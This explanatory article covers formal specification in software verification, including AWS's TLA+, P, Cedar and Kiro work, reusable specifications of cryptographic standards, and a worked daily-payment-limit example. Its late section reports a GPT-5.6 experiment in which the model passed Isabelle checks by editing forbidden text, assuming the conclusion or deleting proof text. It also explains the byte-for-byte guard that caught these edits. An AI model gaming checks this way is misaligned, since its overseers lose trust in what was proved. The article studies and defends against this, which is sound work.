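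A project called libshrincs shows how a serious mistake can survive until somebody tries to explain the specification. It is a small C library for a type of digital signature proposed for Bitcoin. Language models wrote most of its roughly 22,300 lines of Rocq proofs under human guidance. To review the security proof, people need to read only a few hundred lines, which contain the theorem, the definition of an attack and six assumptions about hash functions. In simplified form, the theorem is:

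```
chance of forging a signature ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₆
```

Each ε is an attacker's chance of breaking one of the assumptions. Late in the project, the developers wrote a tutorial to help people who don't know Rocq review these definitions. While writing it, they found that a two-line attack could break four of the six assumptions every time. Four of the ε's were therefore 1, so the theorem proved only that the chance of forgery was at most some number above 1, which is true of any signature scheme. They fixed the definitions but don't guarantee that they caught every mistake.

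*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, similarly reports that most of the human labour went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review carefully over dozens of iterations. A full cryptographic protocol can require reviewers to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

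### Aids to approval

Of the aids, TiCoder's examples have the most direct evidence of helping people. They work best when someone can recognise the intended behaviour from a single input and output. An example can't express a property such as forward secrecy, which concerns everything an attacker might do.

A plain English translation can help people review longer specifications. Succinct had Claude build a document that showed the Lean source beside English versions of the theorems, and reviewers found it significantly easier to use. The English should be translated from the formal text rather than the original request. This back-translation helped Amster and colleagues' AI judges, but no comparable experiment has tested it on people.

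Reviewers can also test a draft against known mistakes, as DeepMind did with the two old bugs. Or someone can write a second specification without seeing the first, as in the CLEVER audit. This restores some of the benefits of authorship, because the second writer has to start from the intent. Both methods can reveal a missing condition that the approver would not have thought of.

Giving reviewers less to read also helps. Spiwack recommends keeping the statements that matter separate from the proofs, so that any change to the statements stands out. Lahiri points out that one well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, though reviewers still need to check the definitions it uses.

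These aids work only if somebody uses them. About 325 of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Xena recommends running several tests before relying on AI-generated Lean, but noted in November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to those papers.

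## Who writes specifications at Amazon Web Services and similar firms?

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used formal specifications since 2011 and has published detailed accounts of who writes them. Product engineers write many of the specifications for designs, while specialists usually write the ones that AWS proves code against. Most of these accounts come from people who introduced the methods at AWS or who build the tools, so they are better evidence of what firms can do than of how often the methods work.

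### Product engineers and TLA+

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how product engineers at AWS began to specify designs in TLA+. The engineer writes down the steps a system can take and the failures that can occur around it, such as lost messages and crashed servers. The engineer also states the properties that must always hold, for example that the system never loses saved data. A model checker then searches for a sequence of steps that breaks one of these properties.

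The engineer who created the fault-tolerance mechanisms of DynamoDB, an AWS database, learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification of them in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data after a certain sequence of failures and recoveries. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed the bug. Another engineer specified an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The checker found that bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed didn't work.

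By 2015, seven teams at Amazon Web Services were using TLA+, and engineers had applied it to ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues report that engineers at every level got useful results within two to three weeks, sometimes by studying in their own time. Two engineers separately specified the same algorithm in different styles, and both found the same critical bug. This suggests the results don't depend much on who writes the specification. But these two may not be typical, since one had brought TLA+ to the company and the other had taken it up without much persuasion.

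Later accounts make learning TLA+ sound harder. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) says that many engineers struggled to become productive with it, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than programming. The estimate of two to three weeks probably describes people who had a pressing problem and kept going. The slides for *TLA+ at AWS* (Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche, 2023) say that engineers learn TLA+ in less than a week, but add "survival bias?" Brooker (2022) recalls that some colleagues didn't believe anyone could win the battle against bugs, and that others hadn't yet suffered enough from them to want help.

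AWS has therefore developed another language, P, since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as components that move between states and exchange messages, which is closer to how they build services. Storage, database and computing teams use it. One team used P to redesign part of S3, AWS's main storage service, so that reading a file always returns the latest version. Modelling the new protocol exposed several design mistakes before they reached customers.

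Checking a design doesn't establish that the code follows it. According to Newcombe and colleagues, engineers ask about this most often, and nobody knows whether the code matches the design. AWS has since built PObserve, a tool that compares logs from running systems with their P specifications, but it can only check behaviour that the logs record.

### Reference models in S3

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes a specification kept alongside the code. ShardStore, the program that stores S3's data on disks, has about 44,000 lines of Rust. Its specification is 450 lines of reference models, which are simple programs that behave as ShardStore should. For instance, where ShardStore uses a complicated data structure spread across a disk, the reference model uses an ordinary table of keys and values.

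A testing program runs random sequences of operations on both and compares their contents after each step:

```
Operation:         store a = 5     clean up disk     delete a
Reference model:   {a = 5}         {a = 5}           { }
ShardStore:        {a = 5}         {a = 5}           { }
```

If the clean-up lost the stored value, ShardStore's second entry would be empty and the test would fail. This comparison would be too strict after a crash, because ShardStore's design allows a crash to lose some recent data. Bornholt and colleagues therefore extended the models to define which data a crash may lose.

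Two specialists worked full-time on the models and tests for nine months, and a third joined them for three. They then handed the work over to the product engineers, none of whom had used formal methods before. The engineers have since made almost all the changes to the models, but most of the test code still came from the specialists. The engineers were the last to edit 18 percent of its lines, and only three of them had written more than 100 lines each.

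The choice of Rust made this handover possible. The specialists had started with modelling languages they knew, but switched after discussing long-term maintenance with the team.

The checks stopped 16 problems from reaching production. Most could have lost or corrupted data, and two were errors in the reference models. The checks missed a bug because every test had used a cache so large that the faulty code never ran. A human reviewer later caught it. The checks don't cover much of the code that interprets messages, routes requests and applies business rules.

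### Cedar and the main authorization engine

Cedar is a language that developers use to write rules about who may do what in an application. Each rule, or policy, permits or forbids certain actions. The way Cedar combines policies is simple to specify:

```
allow  ⇔  at least one "permit" policy applies
          and no "forbid" policy applies
```

According to *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024), Cedar's specification is a working model of Cedar in Lean. The team included specialists as well as software engineers. The part of the model that evaluates policies takes 897 lines, compared with 4,877 in the Rust program that customers use. The team proves properties of the model, for example that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. They test whether the Rust program matches the model, rather than proving it, by giving both the same random inputs and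 comparing the results. Cedar now goes through about 100 million of these tests every night, according to *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026).

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, the part of Cedar that checks policies for mistakes, including one that could have kept it running forever. Random testing found another 21 bugs, ten of them by comparing the Lean model with the Rust program. In some of these cases the model was wrong. For example, it rejected "::", which is a valid internet address.

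In another case, the two versions disagreed about the length of a piece of text. A national flag emoji has a length of 1, 2 or 8, depending on whether one counts visible characters, Unicode code points or bytes. Writing the specification separately from the code revealed that nobody had decided which of these "length" should mean, so the team dropped the feature before release.

The proofs don't show that a customer's own policies are right. When a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy. So if someone misspells "owner" as "pwner" in a "forbid" policy, the prohibition may have no effect. The validator can catch such mistakes, but only if the customer uses it.

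AWS went further with its main authorization engine and proved that the code meets its specification. The engine decides whether to allow requests to more than 200 services and runs a billion times per second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues) describes a four-year project to replace it with a verified version, which AWS deployed in 2024. The team of specialists included Rustan Leino, who created Dafny.

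The old engine had no formal specification. The team read its Java code and documentation, then wrote a specification in Dafny meant to describe the same behaviour. They proved 52 statements that they expected to be true of the specification. They also ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared their decisions.

The comparison exposed details that the specification had missed. The team deployed eight versions for testing, and the last one agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic. Testing and validation took about a third of the total effort, as much as writing the specification, code and proofs. This method suits software whose existing behaviour people want to keep, but it doesn't work for a new program, which has no predecessor to compare it with.

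AWS reserves proofs mainly for security boundaries like this one. Brooker and Desai say proofs can justify their considerable cost there, and give Firecracker, which isolates customers' virtual machines, as another example. In *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*, Parno (2026) adds key components of the Nitro Isolation Engine to these examples.

### Kiro and plain-language specifications

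AWS also uses "specification" for documents written in ordinary language. In spec-driven development, people write down what the software should do, usually with help from AI, before AI agents write the code. Marc Brooker, an AWS vice president, says in Software Engineering Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026) that the word "specification" suggests a formality that isn't necessarily required, and that even sketches on a whiteboard can count.

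Brooker expects people to review these specifications and read much less of the code, just as programmers stopped reading the machine-level code that compilers produce. This sounds like the proposal to have people review a formal specification while a checker verifies the code, but a plain-language document provides much less assurance. The specifications in use at AWS differ in how anyone checks the code against them:

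| Specification | Who usually writes it | How AWS checks the code |
|---|---|---|
| TLA+ design | Product engineers | No direct check |
| P design | Product engineers | Comparison with logs, where teams use PObserve |
| ShardStore reference models | Specialists, then product engineers | Random tests and model checking |
| Cedar's Lean model | A team that includes specialists | Random tests |
| Main authorization engine | Specialists | Proof, plus comparison with the old engine |
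| Kiro requirements | AI, with people reviewing | Tests generated from the requirements |

Kiro, AWS's tool for spec-driven development, turns a prompt into requirements, a design, a list of tasks and finally code. Brooker describes using it to build software that connects Java programs to a database. One requirement was that every connection attempt must include an authorization token, and Kiro generated tests that tried many ways of connecting. Such tests can cover far more cases than a person would write, but not every possible case.

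Kiro has also had an optional formal check since May 2026. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains that a language model translates each requirement into logic several times. A solver then groups the translations that are logically equivalent, and the tool measures how much the groups disagree. The measure is called semantic entropy. If the groups contain shares p₁, …, pₙ of the translations, the standard formula is:

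```
H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)
```

If ten translations all agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 1, and if all ten differ, H is about 3.3. When H is low, Kiro uses the most common translation. When H is very high, Kiro discards the translations because the requirement needs rewording. In between, it asks the user to choose between two meanings, such as whether "remove the record" means deleting it permanently or only hiding it from users.

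The solver also checks for contradictions between requirements. In one example, one requirement is that orders for out-of-stock goods go on backorder, while another forbids all backorders. No program can satisfy both when a customer orders an out-of-stock item.

These questions let people clarify what they want without learning a formal language. But like TiCoder's tests, they can't reveal a misreading that the model makes every time. Users never see the logical translation, so they can't spot the mistake there, and they can even let another AI model answer the questions.

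The tool can also add requirements that nobody requested. In Kiro's example, a user wants property owners to be able to delete properties they no longer manage. The analysis expands five acceptance criteria into eight, and one of the new criteria prevents deletion if the property has active leases. The new rule may be sensible, but the user has to notice it and decide whether it is right.

In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026), Cook, who leads much of this work at AWS, says that two of the biggest challenges are translating ordinary language into formal specifications and getting groups of people to agree on rules and what they mean. AWS had trouble reaching such agreement when it tried to settle the details of its own access policies.

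Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, is a vice president at AWS and chief architect of the nonprofit that develops Lean. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) reports de Moura's view that engineers may spend more of their time specifying what software should do and checking whether the specifications capture what people want. De Moura also describes proofs as guardrails that let AI agents try optimisations engineers might avoid. After agents optimised the verified compression library lean-zip, it compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds in one benchmark, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library, though some other libraries were still faster.

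Lorica advises most teams to start by using these methods to find bugs rather than to verify whole applications. AWS is doing this too. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) announced a technique that combines AI with automated reasoning to find rare bugs. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026) that the technique found nearly 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems in a month. Developers can judge a reproducible bug without first agreeing on everything the system should do.

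### Chips, railways and Rust libraries

Intel used TLA+ to check chip designs before engineers wrote the detailed hardware code. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* reports that a new component had the fewest bugs per line of hardware code. Only one bug in the component's internal design turned up in finished chips in the areas that the early formal work covered. It came from an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols. As with Mars Polar Lander, the check did not catch a false assumption about the surroundings. Lamport created TLA+, so this is another account by someone who favours the method.

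In railway signalling, engineers have used the B method for decades. They start with an abstract specification, which might say that two trains must never occupy the same section of track. They then add detail in stages, proving that each stage preserves the properties of the previous one, until they can translate the result into code. The best-known example is the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. Specialist engineers at the supplier wrote the formal models for its safety-critical software. Newcombe and colleagues considered safety-critical control systems like these less complex than their own, so the method's success in railways doesn't show that it would suit cloud services.

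Google is trying to get product developers to write specifications for a small but risky kind of Rust code, which is marked "unsafe" because the compiler can't guarantee that it uses memory correctly. According to slides from Lean, this code accounts for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software. A Google team is building a tool called Anneal that lets developers write Lean specifications in comments beside the unsafe code. AI agents can then write the code and proofs. Lorica reports that at Microsoft, experts remain responsible for the important specifications in the company's verified cryptography.

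### What firms choose to specify

No published figure gives the share of AWS's systems that have a formal specification. Drăgoi and Schwiderski-Grosche found more than 100 TLA+ models in the company's code, but one service may have several models, so this count doesn't give the share of its 200 or more services that have one. They describe the use of TLA+ as "sporadic". Typically, an engineer with a difficult problem hears about TLA+, writes a model and moves on. Whether a system gets a specification may therefore depend partly on who happens to work on it.

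Even so, firms tend to specify systems whose failures are serious and whose behaviour is hard to test completely, such as chips and railway signals. AWS specifies storage, access control and the separation of customers from one another. Failures in these systems could destroy data or expose it to the wrong people, and many other services rely on them. Their bugs often require unusual combinations of events that ordinary tests miss.

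It also helps if people can state the important property briefly. For example, a storage system should return what someone stored in it, and a "forbid" policy should override a "permit" policy. Performance problems are harder. A slow server can cause other computers to repeat their requests, which slows the server even more. Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model and predict such behaviour in a real system. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai reported some progress with simulations but still considered the tools early-stage.

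A firm can also apply one property to many systems, as with the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries. Cook describes an Amazon-wide analysis that follows data through whole services. It checks, for instance, that services always encrypt stored data and never write passwords or other credentials to their logs.

AWS's record is limited evidence about other software because engineers chose problems where formal methods were likely to help, and those who benefited were the most likely to write about it. Newcombe and colleagues say all seven teams found TLA+ valuable but don't report how many engineers tried it and gave up. A company that wanted to specify its billing system would have to describe many detailed business rules, and ShardStore's checks mostly left out that kind of code.

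## Can specifications be written once and reused?

A company's billing rules describe one program, so the company has to specify them itself. But a specification of a processor or an encryption standard can be reused for every program that runs on the processor or implements the standard. The more programs have in common, the less specification work people have to do for each one.

### How reuse spreads the cost

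Leip separates the things people must check by hand into one-time costs, such as the proof checker and the model of how programs run, and statements about each particular program. If the shared part takes S hours of human work, n programs use it, and each program needs c hours of its own, then:

```
human hours per verified program = S/n + c
```

Here are some illustrative figures for S = 1,000 hours:

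| Programs that share the work | Hours per program if c = 10 | Hours per program if c = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 110 | 300 |
| 100 | 20 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 201 |

If each user must spend 10 hours of their own (c = 10), having a thousand users cuts the total hours per user by a factor of about 90. If c = 200, it cuts them only by a factor of six, because each user must still spend those 200 hours.

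A general specification usually takes longer to write than one for a single program. Suppose a shared specification takes S hours to write, plus c hours for each program that uses it, and a separate specification takes u hours per program. Sharing saves work only when the number of programs is greater than S/(u − c). With S = 1,000, u = 60 and c = 10, that means more than 20 programs.

The program-specific cost can still be large in practice. In Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, the verification company describes a typical pilot project as four to eight weeks of work for two engineers. The first one usually covers a single function or small module, although the company builds on shared tools and libraries. (This includes the proofs as well as the specification.)

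### Models of processors and languages

A processor model defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. Once written and checked, it can be reused in proofs about any program for that processor. AlphaProof Code's proofs about Signal rely on such a model for AArch64 (ARM64).

So far, several groups have written their own processor models. Apple has published an ARM64 model too, but it is written in Isabelle, so DeepMind's Lean proofs can't use it directly. Kraken, a Lean model of x86 processors, began after a workshop in December 2025. Zellic and V12 started another Lean model in September 2026.

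A processor model may also fit fewer programs than its name suggests. Zellic and V12's model covers programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their library code. Their main proof also assumes the exact processor of their test machine. glibc, the usual C library on Linux, uses different code on different processors, so on an older x86 processor it might use a routine that the proof doesn't cover. On the test machine, glibc's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The same routine in musl, a simpler library, has 14 instructions and 4 jumps on RISC-V.

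Sharing has gone further for programming languages. Microsoft, Runtime Verification and the Signal project described below all use Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean.

### Published standards as specifications

Cryptographic specifications suit reuse because many companies implement the same public standards. One of these standards is ML-KEM, the method for agreeing on secret keys, whose specification in libcrux contained a rounding error. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company translated this standard into Lean for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library.

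The Lean specification follows the standard as closely as possible. Where the standard uses three nested loops to update 256 numbers, the Lean version does too, so a reviewer can compare the two line by line. AI agents help draft the specification, and people audit it. Microsoft can also run it as a program and compare its results with official test cases. This test would almost certainly have exposed the rounding error in libcrux, because the error changes the encrypted output. Microsoft has now proved that the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview versions of Windows meets these specifications.

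Apple's engineers translated ML-KEM and the digital signature standard ML-DSA into Isabelle by hand. They proved that the C code in corecrypto, the encryption library on more than 2.5 billion Apple devices, matches the translation. The proofs took more than 50,000 steps, and much of the effort went into lemmas that the engineers could reuse in other proofs.

Apple also reused the finished proofs. Some routines have a faster version in ARM64 assembly language, which looks nothing like the standard. Apple proved each assembly version equivalent to the C routine it replaces, so the verified C code served as its specification.

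The work exposed an error in someone else's proof and a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, have produced wrong output that no existing test would have detected. But Apple still trusts the compiler that translates the C code, and because of a limitation in one tool, it relies on ordinary tests for some message lengths in ML-DSA.

Microsoft, Apple and the developers of libcrux have therefore each formalised ML-KEM separately. This repeats work they could have shared, but it also creates independent versions to compare. Sosso and colleagues found many errors in CLEVER by making this kind of comparison.

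### General properties and libraries of definitions

Some properties fit almost any program, such as memory safety and the no-crash property that Anthropic and Theorem applied to 123 libraries. Rust's compiler already checks memory safety outside "unsafe" code, so Runtime Verification's engineers don't prove it again and can concentrate on whether the code computes the right result.

Other properties share a form but not their content. In 1999 Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett surveyed more than 500 specifications for model checkers and found that most fitted a small catalogue of patterns. One of these is the response pattern:

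```
always (P → eventually S)
```

P might be "a customer sends a request" and S might be "the customer receives an answer". The pattern includes the "always" that people tend to forget when they write temporal logic, but someone still has to choose P and S. Later researchers extended the catalogue to properties with time limits and probabilities.

Libraries of definitions also save work, by giving people precise terms for writing specifications. The model for these is Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. The SampCert project used Mathlib's Fourier analysis to verify code that adds random noise to data to protect people's privacy, and AWS uses that code in a product.

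CSLib is supposed to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics (de Moura, 2026, *Why Lean?*). Its steering committee includes people from Amazon, Google DeepMind and Stanford. ArkLib is narrower and defines the mathematics behind a family of cryptographic proofs that let one computer check that another did a calculation correctly. Runtime Verification used ArkLib's definition of one step, called folding, as the specification for a Rust function in Plonky3, a library that produces such proofs.

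Two problems made this harder than looking up a definition. The libraries and translation tools needed different versions of Lean, so no project could use them all until their maintainers agreed on one. Aeneas also couldn't translate the original folding function, so the engineers rewrote its mathematical core in simpler Rust and verified the new version. Someone therefore has to check that the new version behaves like the function people run.

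### From internet standards to verified parsers

A parser is code that reads incoming data and checks its format. Parsers are a common source of security flaws, partly because programmers turn a standard's prose into fast, low-level code by hand. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) mentions the Linux code that reads the headers of TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. That code was nearly 20 years old when developers fixed a memory error in it in 2019.

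EverParse, a tool developed partly at Microsoft, removes the need to write the code by hand. A person describes the message format in a small language called 3D, and EverParse generates C code that provably accepts exactly the messages that fit the description and never reads outside the message. For UDP, a simple internet protocol, 8 lines of 3D produce 158 lines of C. The language, the code generator and their proofs are reused across formats, so each new format needs only a new description. Lahiri places languages like 3D at the far end of a spectrum that starts with simple tests, because the specification is complete enough to produce the program.

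The descriptions still take work. Microsoft used about 5,000 lines of 3D for networking software, including parts of Windows 11, and people spent 18 months working out what those lines should be. 3DGen was an attempt to speed this up with GPT-4:

1. AI agents read the standard and draft a description in 3D.
2. The 3D compiler reports any errors of syntax, and the agents correct them.
3. A solver generates test messages that exercise the different branches of a draft.
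4. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, labels each message valid or invalid.
5. The agents revise the draft until it agrees with the labels or they run out of attempts.

Fakhoury and colleagues used an AI system to draft specifications for 20 internet formats. For nine of them, at least one of the system's five attempts produced a draft that passed the tests. For the other 11, Wireshark had labeled some messages as valid that broke the researchers' reading of the standard. After the researchers corrected those labels by hand, the system had a passing draft for all 20 formats.

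Passing the tests didn't make a draft faithful. Because 3D is so small, a solver can compare two descriptions directly by searching for a message that one accepts and the other rejects. If no such message exists in either direction, the descriptions are equivalent. Seven of the formats already had descriptions by EverParse's own creators, and the comparison gave these results:

| Format | Result |
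|---|---|
| IPv6, Ethernet | Equivalent |
| UDP | The experts had left out a condition on the length |
| ICMP, VXLAN | The experts had made a field too short |
| IPv4, TCP | The AI draft had left out conditions |

Three of the seven expert descriptions were wrong, and EverParse's maintainers accepted corrections to all three. The agents' mistakes show how much they depended on the tests. When the researchers added tests based on the experts' IPv4 description, the agents produced two drafts equivalent to it. Current models would probably need fewer attempts than GPT-4, but a better model alone wouldn't correct Wireshark's labels.

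### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is a public project to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code in Lean. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the nonprofit that develops Lean announced it in April 2026. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, Signal protects the messages of more than 100 million people. Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, sets out the stages:

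| Stage | Work |
|---|---|
| 1A | Define the protocols, the attackers and the security properties |
| 1B | Translate Rust functions into Lean and verify them one by one |
| 2 | Connect the protocols to the functions |
| 3A | Cover the management of messaging sessions |
| 3B | Cover the protocols in combination |

In this plan, people write the specifications and coding agents can write the proofs, which people check for readability and ease of maintenance. The project also invites the public to supply missing specifications and proofs. A typical specification at stage 1B covers a function that stores a very large number in five 64-bit pieces. It requires the output to equal the input modulo a fixed prime, and each piece to stay below a limit.

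Beneficial AI Foundation's *Security properties* takes its security definitions for PQXDH, Signal's handshake, from a 2024 analysis by Bhargavan and others. *Security properties* describes message secrecy in English as a game in which the attacker may control the network and steal certain keys, but must not be able to distinguish the session key from random data.

The Lean version of this definition is labeled "complete" but declared "opaque", which prevents proofs from using its contents. A theorem whose conclusion is "message secrecy" could then depend on what the project assumes about that term elsewhere. Reviewers would have to read those assumptions as well as the English description.

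Signal Shot's progress by late 2026 is hard to establish. Beneficial AI Foundation's *PostQuantumeXtendedDiffieHellman-model* has a chapter on the secrecy of X3DH, Signal's older handshake, against an attacker who only listens. The foundation's *Protocol bundle* has a roadmap that includes theorems about PQXDH's security against ordinary and quantum attackers. In June, Lean's developers were still making their tools faster because verifying something as large as Signal would otherwise have been too slow.

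Other groups have worked on the same code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes earlier proofs about the core of one new component and says verification of the full codebase is "still some distance away". Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) says the company plans to contribute to Signal Shot. The largest published result came from Google DeepMind, whose AlphaProof Code proofs in November connected security properties of the protocol to compiled code.

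### Shared errors and ambiguous standards

Reuse also spreads mistakes. Suppose each specification has a 2 percent chance of containing a serious error. If 100 programs each have their own specification, about two will probably be affected. If all 100 share one, the expected number is still two, but there is a 98 percent chance that none is affected and a 2 percent chance that all are. A bug in Aeneas could similarly undermine proofs at several organisations at once.

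But a shared specification can justify much more careful review, and its users may find errors that its authors missed. If each of 100 users has an independent 3 percent chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. Users who only download a finished proof, however, have little reason to notice the error.

DeepSpec, a research project that several US universities began in 2016, tried to test specifications by using them in proofs. Its researchers wanted specifications to be "two-sided", meaning that one group proves its code meets a specification while another relies on the same specification to prove something about its own code. The first group's proof is likely to fail if the specification is too strong, and the second group's if it is too weak. The CompCert compiler's model of the C language has been used in both ways. The compiler's proof shows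 that compiled code follows the model, and a separate set of tools uses the model to verify C programs.

Even a perfect translation of a standard inherits the standard's ambiguities. The standard for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 but doesn't clearly say whether a program must reject other versions. 3DGen's drafts rejected them, Wireshark accepted them, and the researchers agreed with the drafts. The VXLAN standard gives the order of some fields only in a diagram.

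A standard can also be stricter than people want. The standard for GRE, a protocol for wrapping one kind of network traffic inside another, requires version number 0, but a related protocol uses 1. A parser that follows the standard would reject version 1 traffic, even if the company running the parser needs to accept both.

### How much software could reuse cover?

None of these projects measured what share of ordinary software could rely on shared specifications. The survey by Dwyer and colleagues comes closest, but it covered only specifications that people had already written for model checkers. A shared specification may also cover only a small part of what a program's users want, as the no-crash property does.

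Runtime Verification says the best candidates are functions with clearly defined inputs and outputs, such as parsers, cryptography and data structures. It advises leaving the code that connects them to ordinary testing. Lahiri asks what a postcondition would mean for code that responds to events, or for a machine-learning system.

A company's billing system could reuse a specification requiring that adding amounts of money never overflows and that transfers neither create nor destroy money. The company would still have to specify which customers get a discount, what happens when someone cancels halfway through a month, and whether a refund includes the delivery charge. Another company would probably answer those questions differently.

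## What happens to specifications when requirements change?

The company's answers will also change over time. It may introduce a new discount or move its billing system to different servers, and a specification that matched the intent last year may not match it now. How much work this creates for people depends on whether the change affects only the code, the intent, or the environment the software runs in.

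Take a function that makes payments from a bank account with a daily limit L. Let a be the amount requested, s the total already counted towards today's limit, and s′ that total afterwards. Ignoring the account balance, the specification is:

```
Precondition:
    a > 0  and  0 ≤ s ≤ L

Postcondition:
    C1:  paid  if and only if  s + a ≤ L
    C2:  s′ = s + a if paid, and s′ = s otherwise
```

With L = 1,000 and s = 900, the function must refuse a payment of 500.

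If a programmer makes the function faster, C1 and C2 still describe what the bank wants, so nobody has to review the specification again. The old proof may not work for the new code, but an AI system can repair it, and the proof checker verifies whether the repair worked.

If the bank decides to exempt transfers to the customer's own savings accounts, C1 becomes wrong. An AI system can draft a new clause, but a person has to confirm that it matches the bank's decision.

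A change in the environment is harder to notice. The specification assumes that s includes every payment the customer has made today, which is true while one server handles them all. If the bank adds a second server, both may read s = 0 at the same time and each approve a payment of 600, for a total of 1,200. The code and the specification haven't changed, so the checker still accepts the proof. A person has to notice that the assumption has failed, or a test of the running system has to reveal it.

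### A daily limit gains an exception

Suppose an AI system drafts the savings exception by changing only C1, where "own" means that the payee is one of the customer's savings accounts:

```
C1:  paid  if and only if  own  or  s + a ≤ L
```

With s = 900, the function must now transfer 500 to savings. The existing code rejects the transfer, so the proof that the code meets C1 no longer holds. An agent can fix this by adding the exception to the code and proving C1 again.

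Another proof breaks for a more interesting reason. C2 adds the transfer to the total, so s′ is 1,400, and it is no longer true that the total never exceeds L. The next payment relies on that invariant, because the precondition requires s ≤ L. No code can satisfy both clauses and preserve the invariant, so somebody at the bank has to decide whether savings transfers count towards the limit. If they do, the precondition has to allow totals above L, and this customer can't pay anyone else for the rest of the day. If they don't, C2 has to change as well. Suppose the bank decides that they don't. The whole difference is then:

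```
−  C1:   paid  if and only if  s + a ≤ L
+  C1:   paid  if and only if  own  or  s + a ≤ L
−  C2:   s′ = s + a if paid, and s′ = s otherwise
+  C2:   s′ = s + a if paid and not own, and s′ = s otherwise
+  own:  the payee is on the customer's list of savings accounts
```

A person can review these five lines without reading any code or proofs. The checker can narrow the review by verifying a proof that the old and new versions accept the same results whenever "own" is false. The reviewer then knows that the rules for paying other people haven't changed, and can concentrate on savings transfers. The definition of "own" still needs care, because the exception makes the limit useless if a thief with the customer's password can add any account to the list.

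Statements outside the five lines may also need revision. If the bank had proved that at most L can leave the account each day, that theorem is now false. An agent would discover this when its proof failed, but a person has to decide what the bank should promise instead.

### Passing the checks by weakening a clause

Suppose the agent's new code compares each payment with L but forgets to add s. With s = 900, it would send 500 to a stranger, so the proof of C1 fails. The right repair is to fix the code. But an agent told only to make the checks pass could edit the clause:

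```
Approved:   paid  if and only if  own  or  s + a ≤ L
Weakened:   paid  if  own  or  s + a ≤ L
```

The weakened clause requires the function to make every permitted payment but not to refuse any others, so the faulty code satisfies it. The invariant that the total never exceeds L would still expose the fault. But the agent could make every proof succeed by adding "own or s + a ≤ L" to the precondition, because the proofs could then assume that nobody ever requests a forbidden payment.

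An AI system did much the same in an experiment that Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) report in *CAPRI*. They gave GPT-5.6 twelve broken Isabelle proofs and ran it 180 times under five workflows. Isabelle accepted the result in 144 runs, but in six of those the model had changed text it was not allowed to edit. It had added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption in one of the six and deleted text around the proof in the other five.

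Their remedy is a rule with two conditions:

```
Accept a repair only if
    Isabelle accepts the new files, and
    everything outside the editable region is identical, byte for byte
```

A separate program checks the second condition and searches for commands that skip a proof. It rejected all six of these results, leaving 138 valid repairs. In a stricter workflow, the model received only the body of the proof and could return nothing else. This produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and no violations, compared with 31 valid repairs and three violations when the model could edit the whole file. The tasks came from the researchers' own projects, and all six violations arose in two of them, so the results don't show how common such edits are elsewhere.

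For the payment function, the protected text would include the precondition, both clauses, the definition of "own" and the invariant. A person would review any change to these. *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models of security protocols. Its system may repair syntax automatically, but has to ask the user before it adds a check or changes what an attacker can do or what is to be proved.

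Agents should be able to change some specifications, because they write many intermediate ones themselves, and some of those are wrong. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes at least two proofs that an agent couldn't finish because its own internal specifications were false. The researchers then let it correct those specifications while the code, the public interface and the trusted library stayed fixed.

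Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) take this approach furthest in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, where they use Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The specifications of xv6's functions take up 85,030 lines, but few of those lines need careful review. The final theorem describes what may appear on the console and depends on only 4,627 lines of definitions, plus a standard model of the processor. If an agent weakens a function's specification too much, the proof of the final theorem fails.

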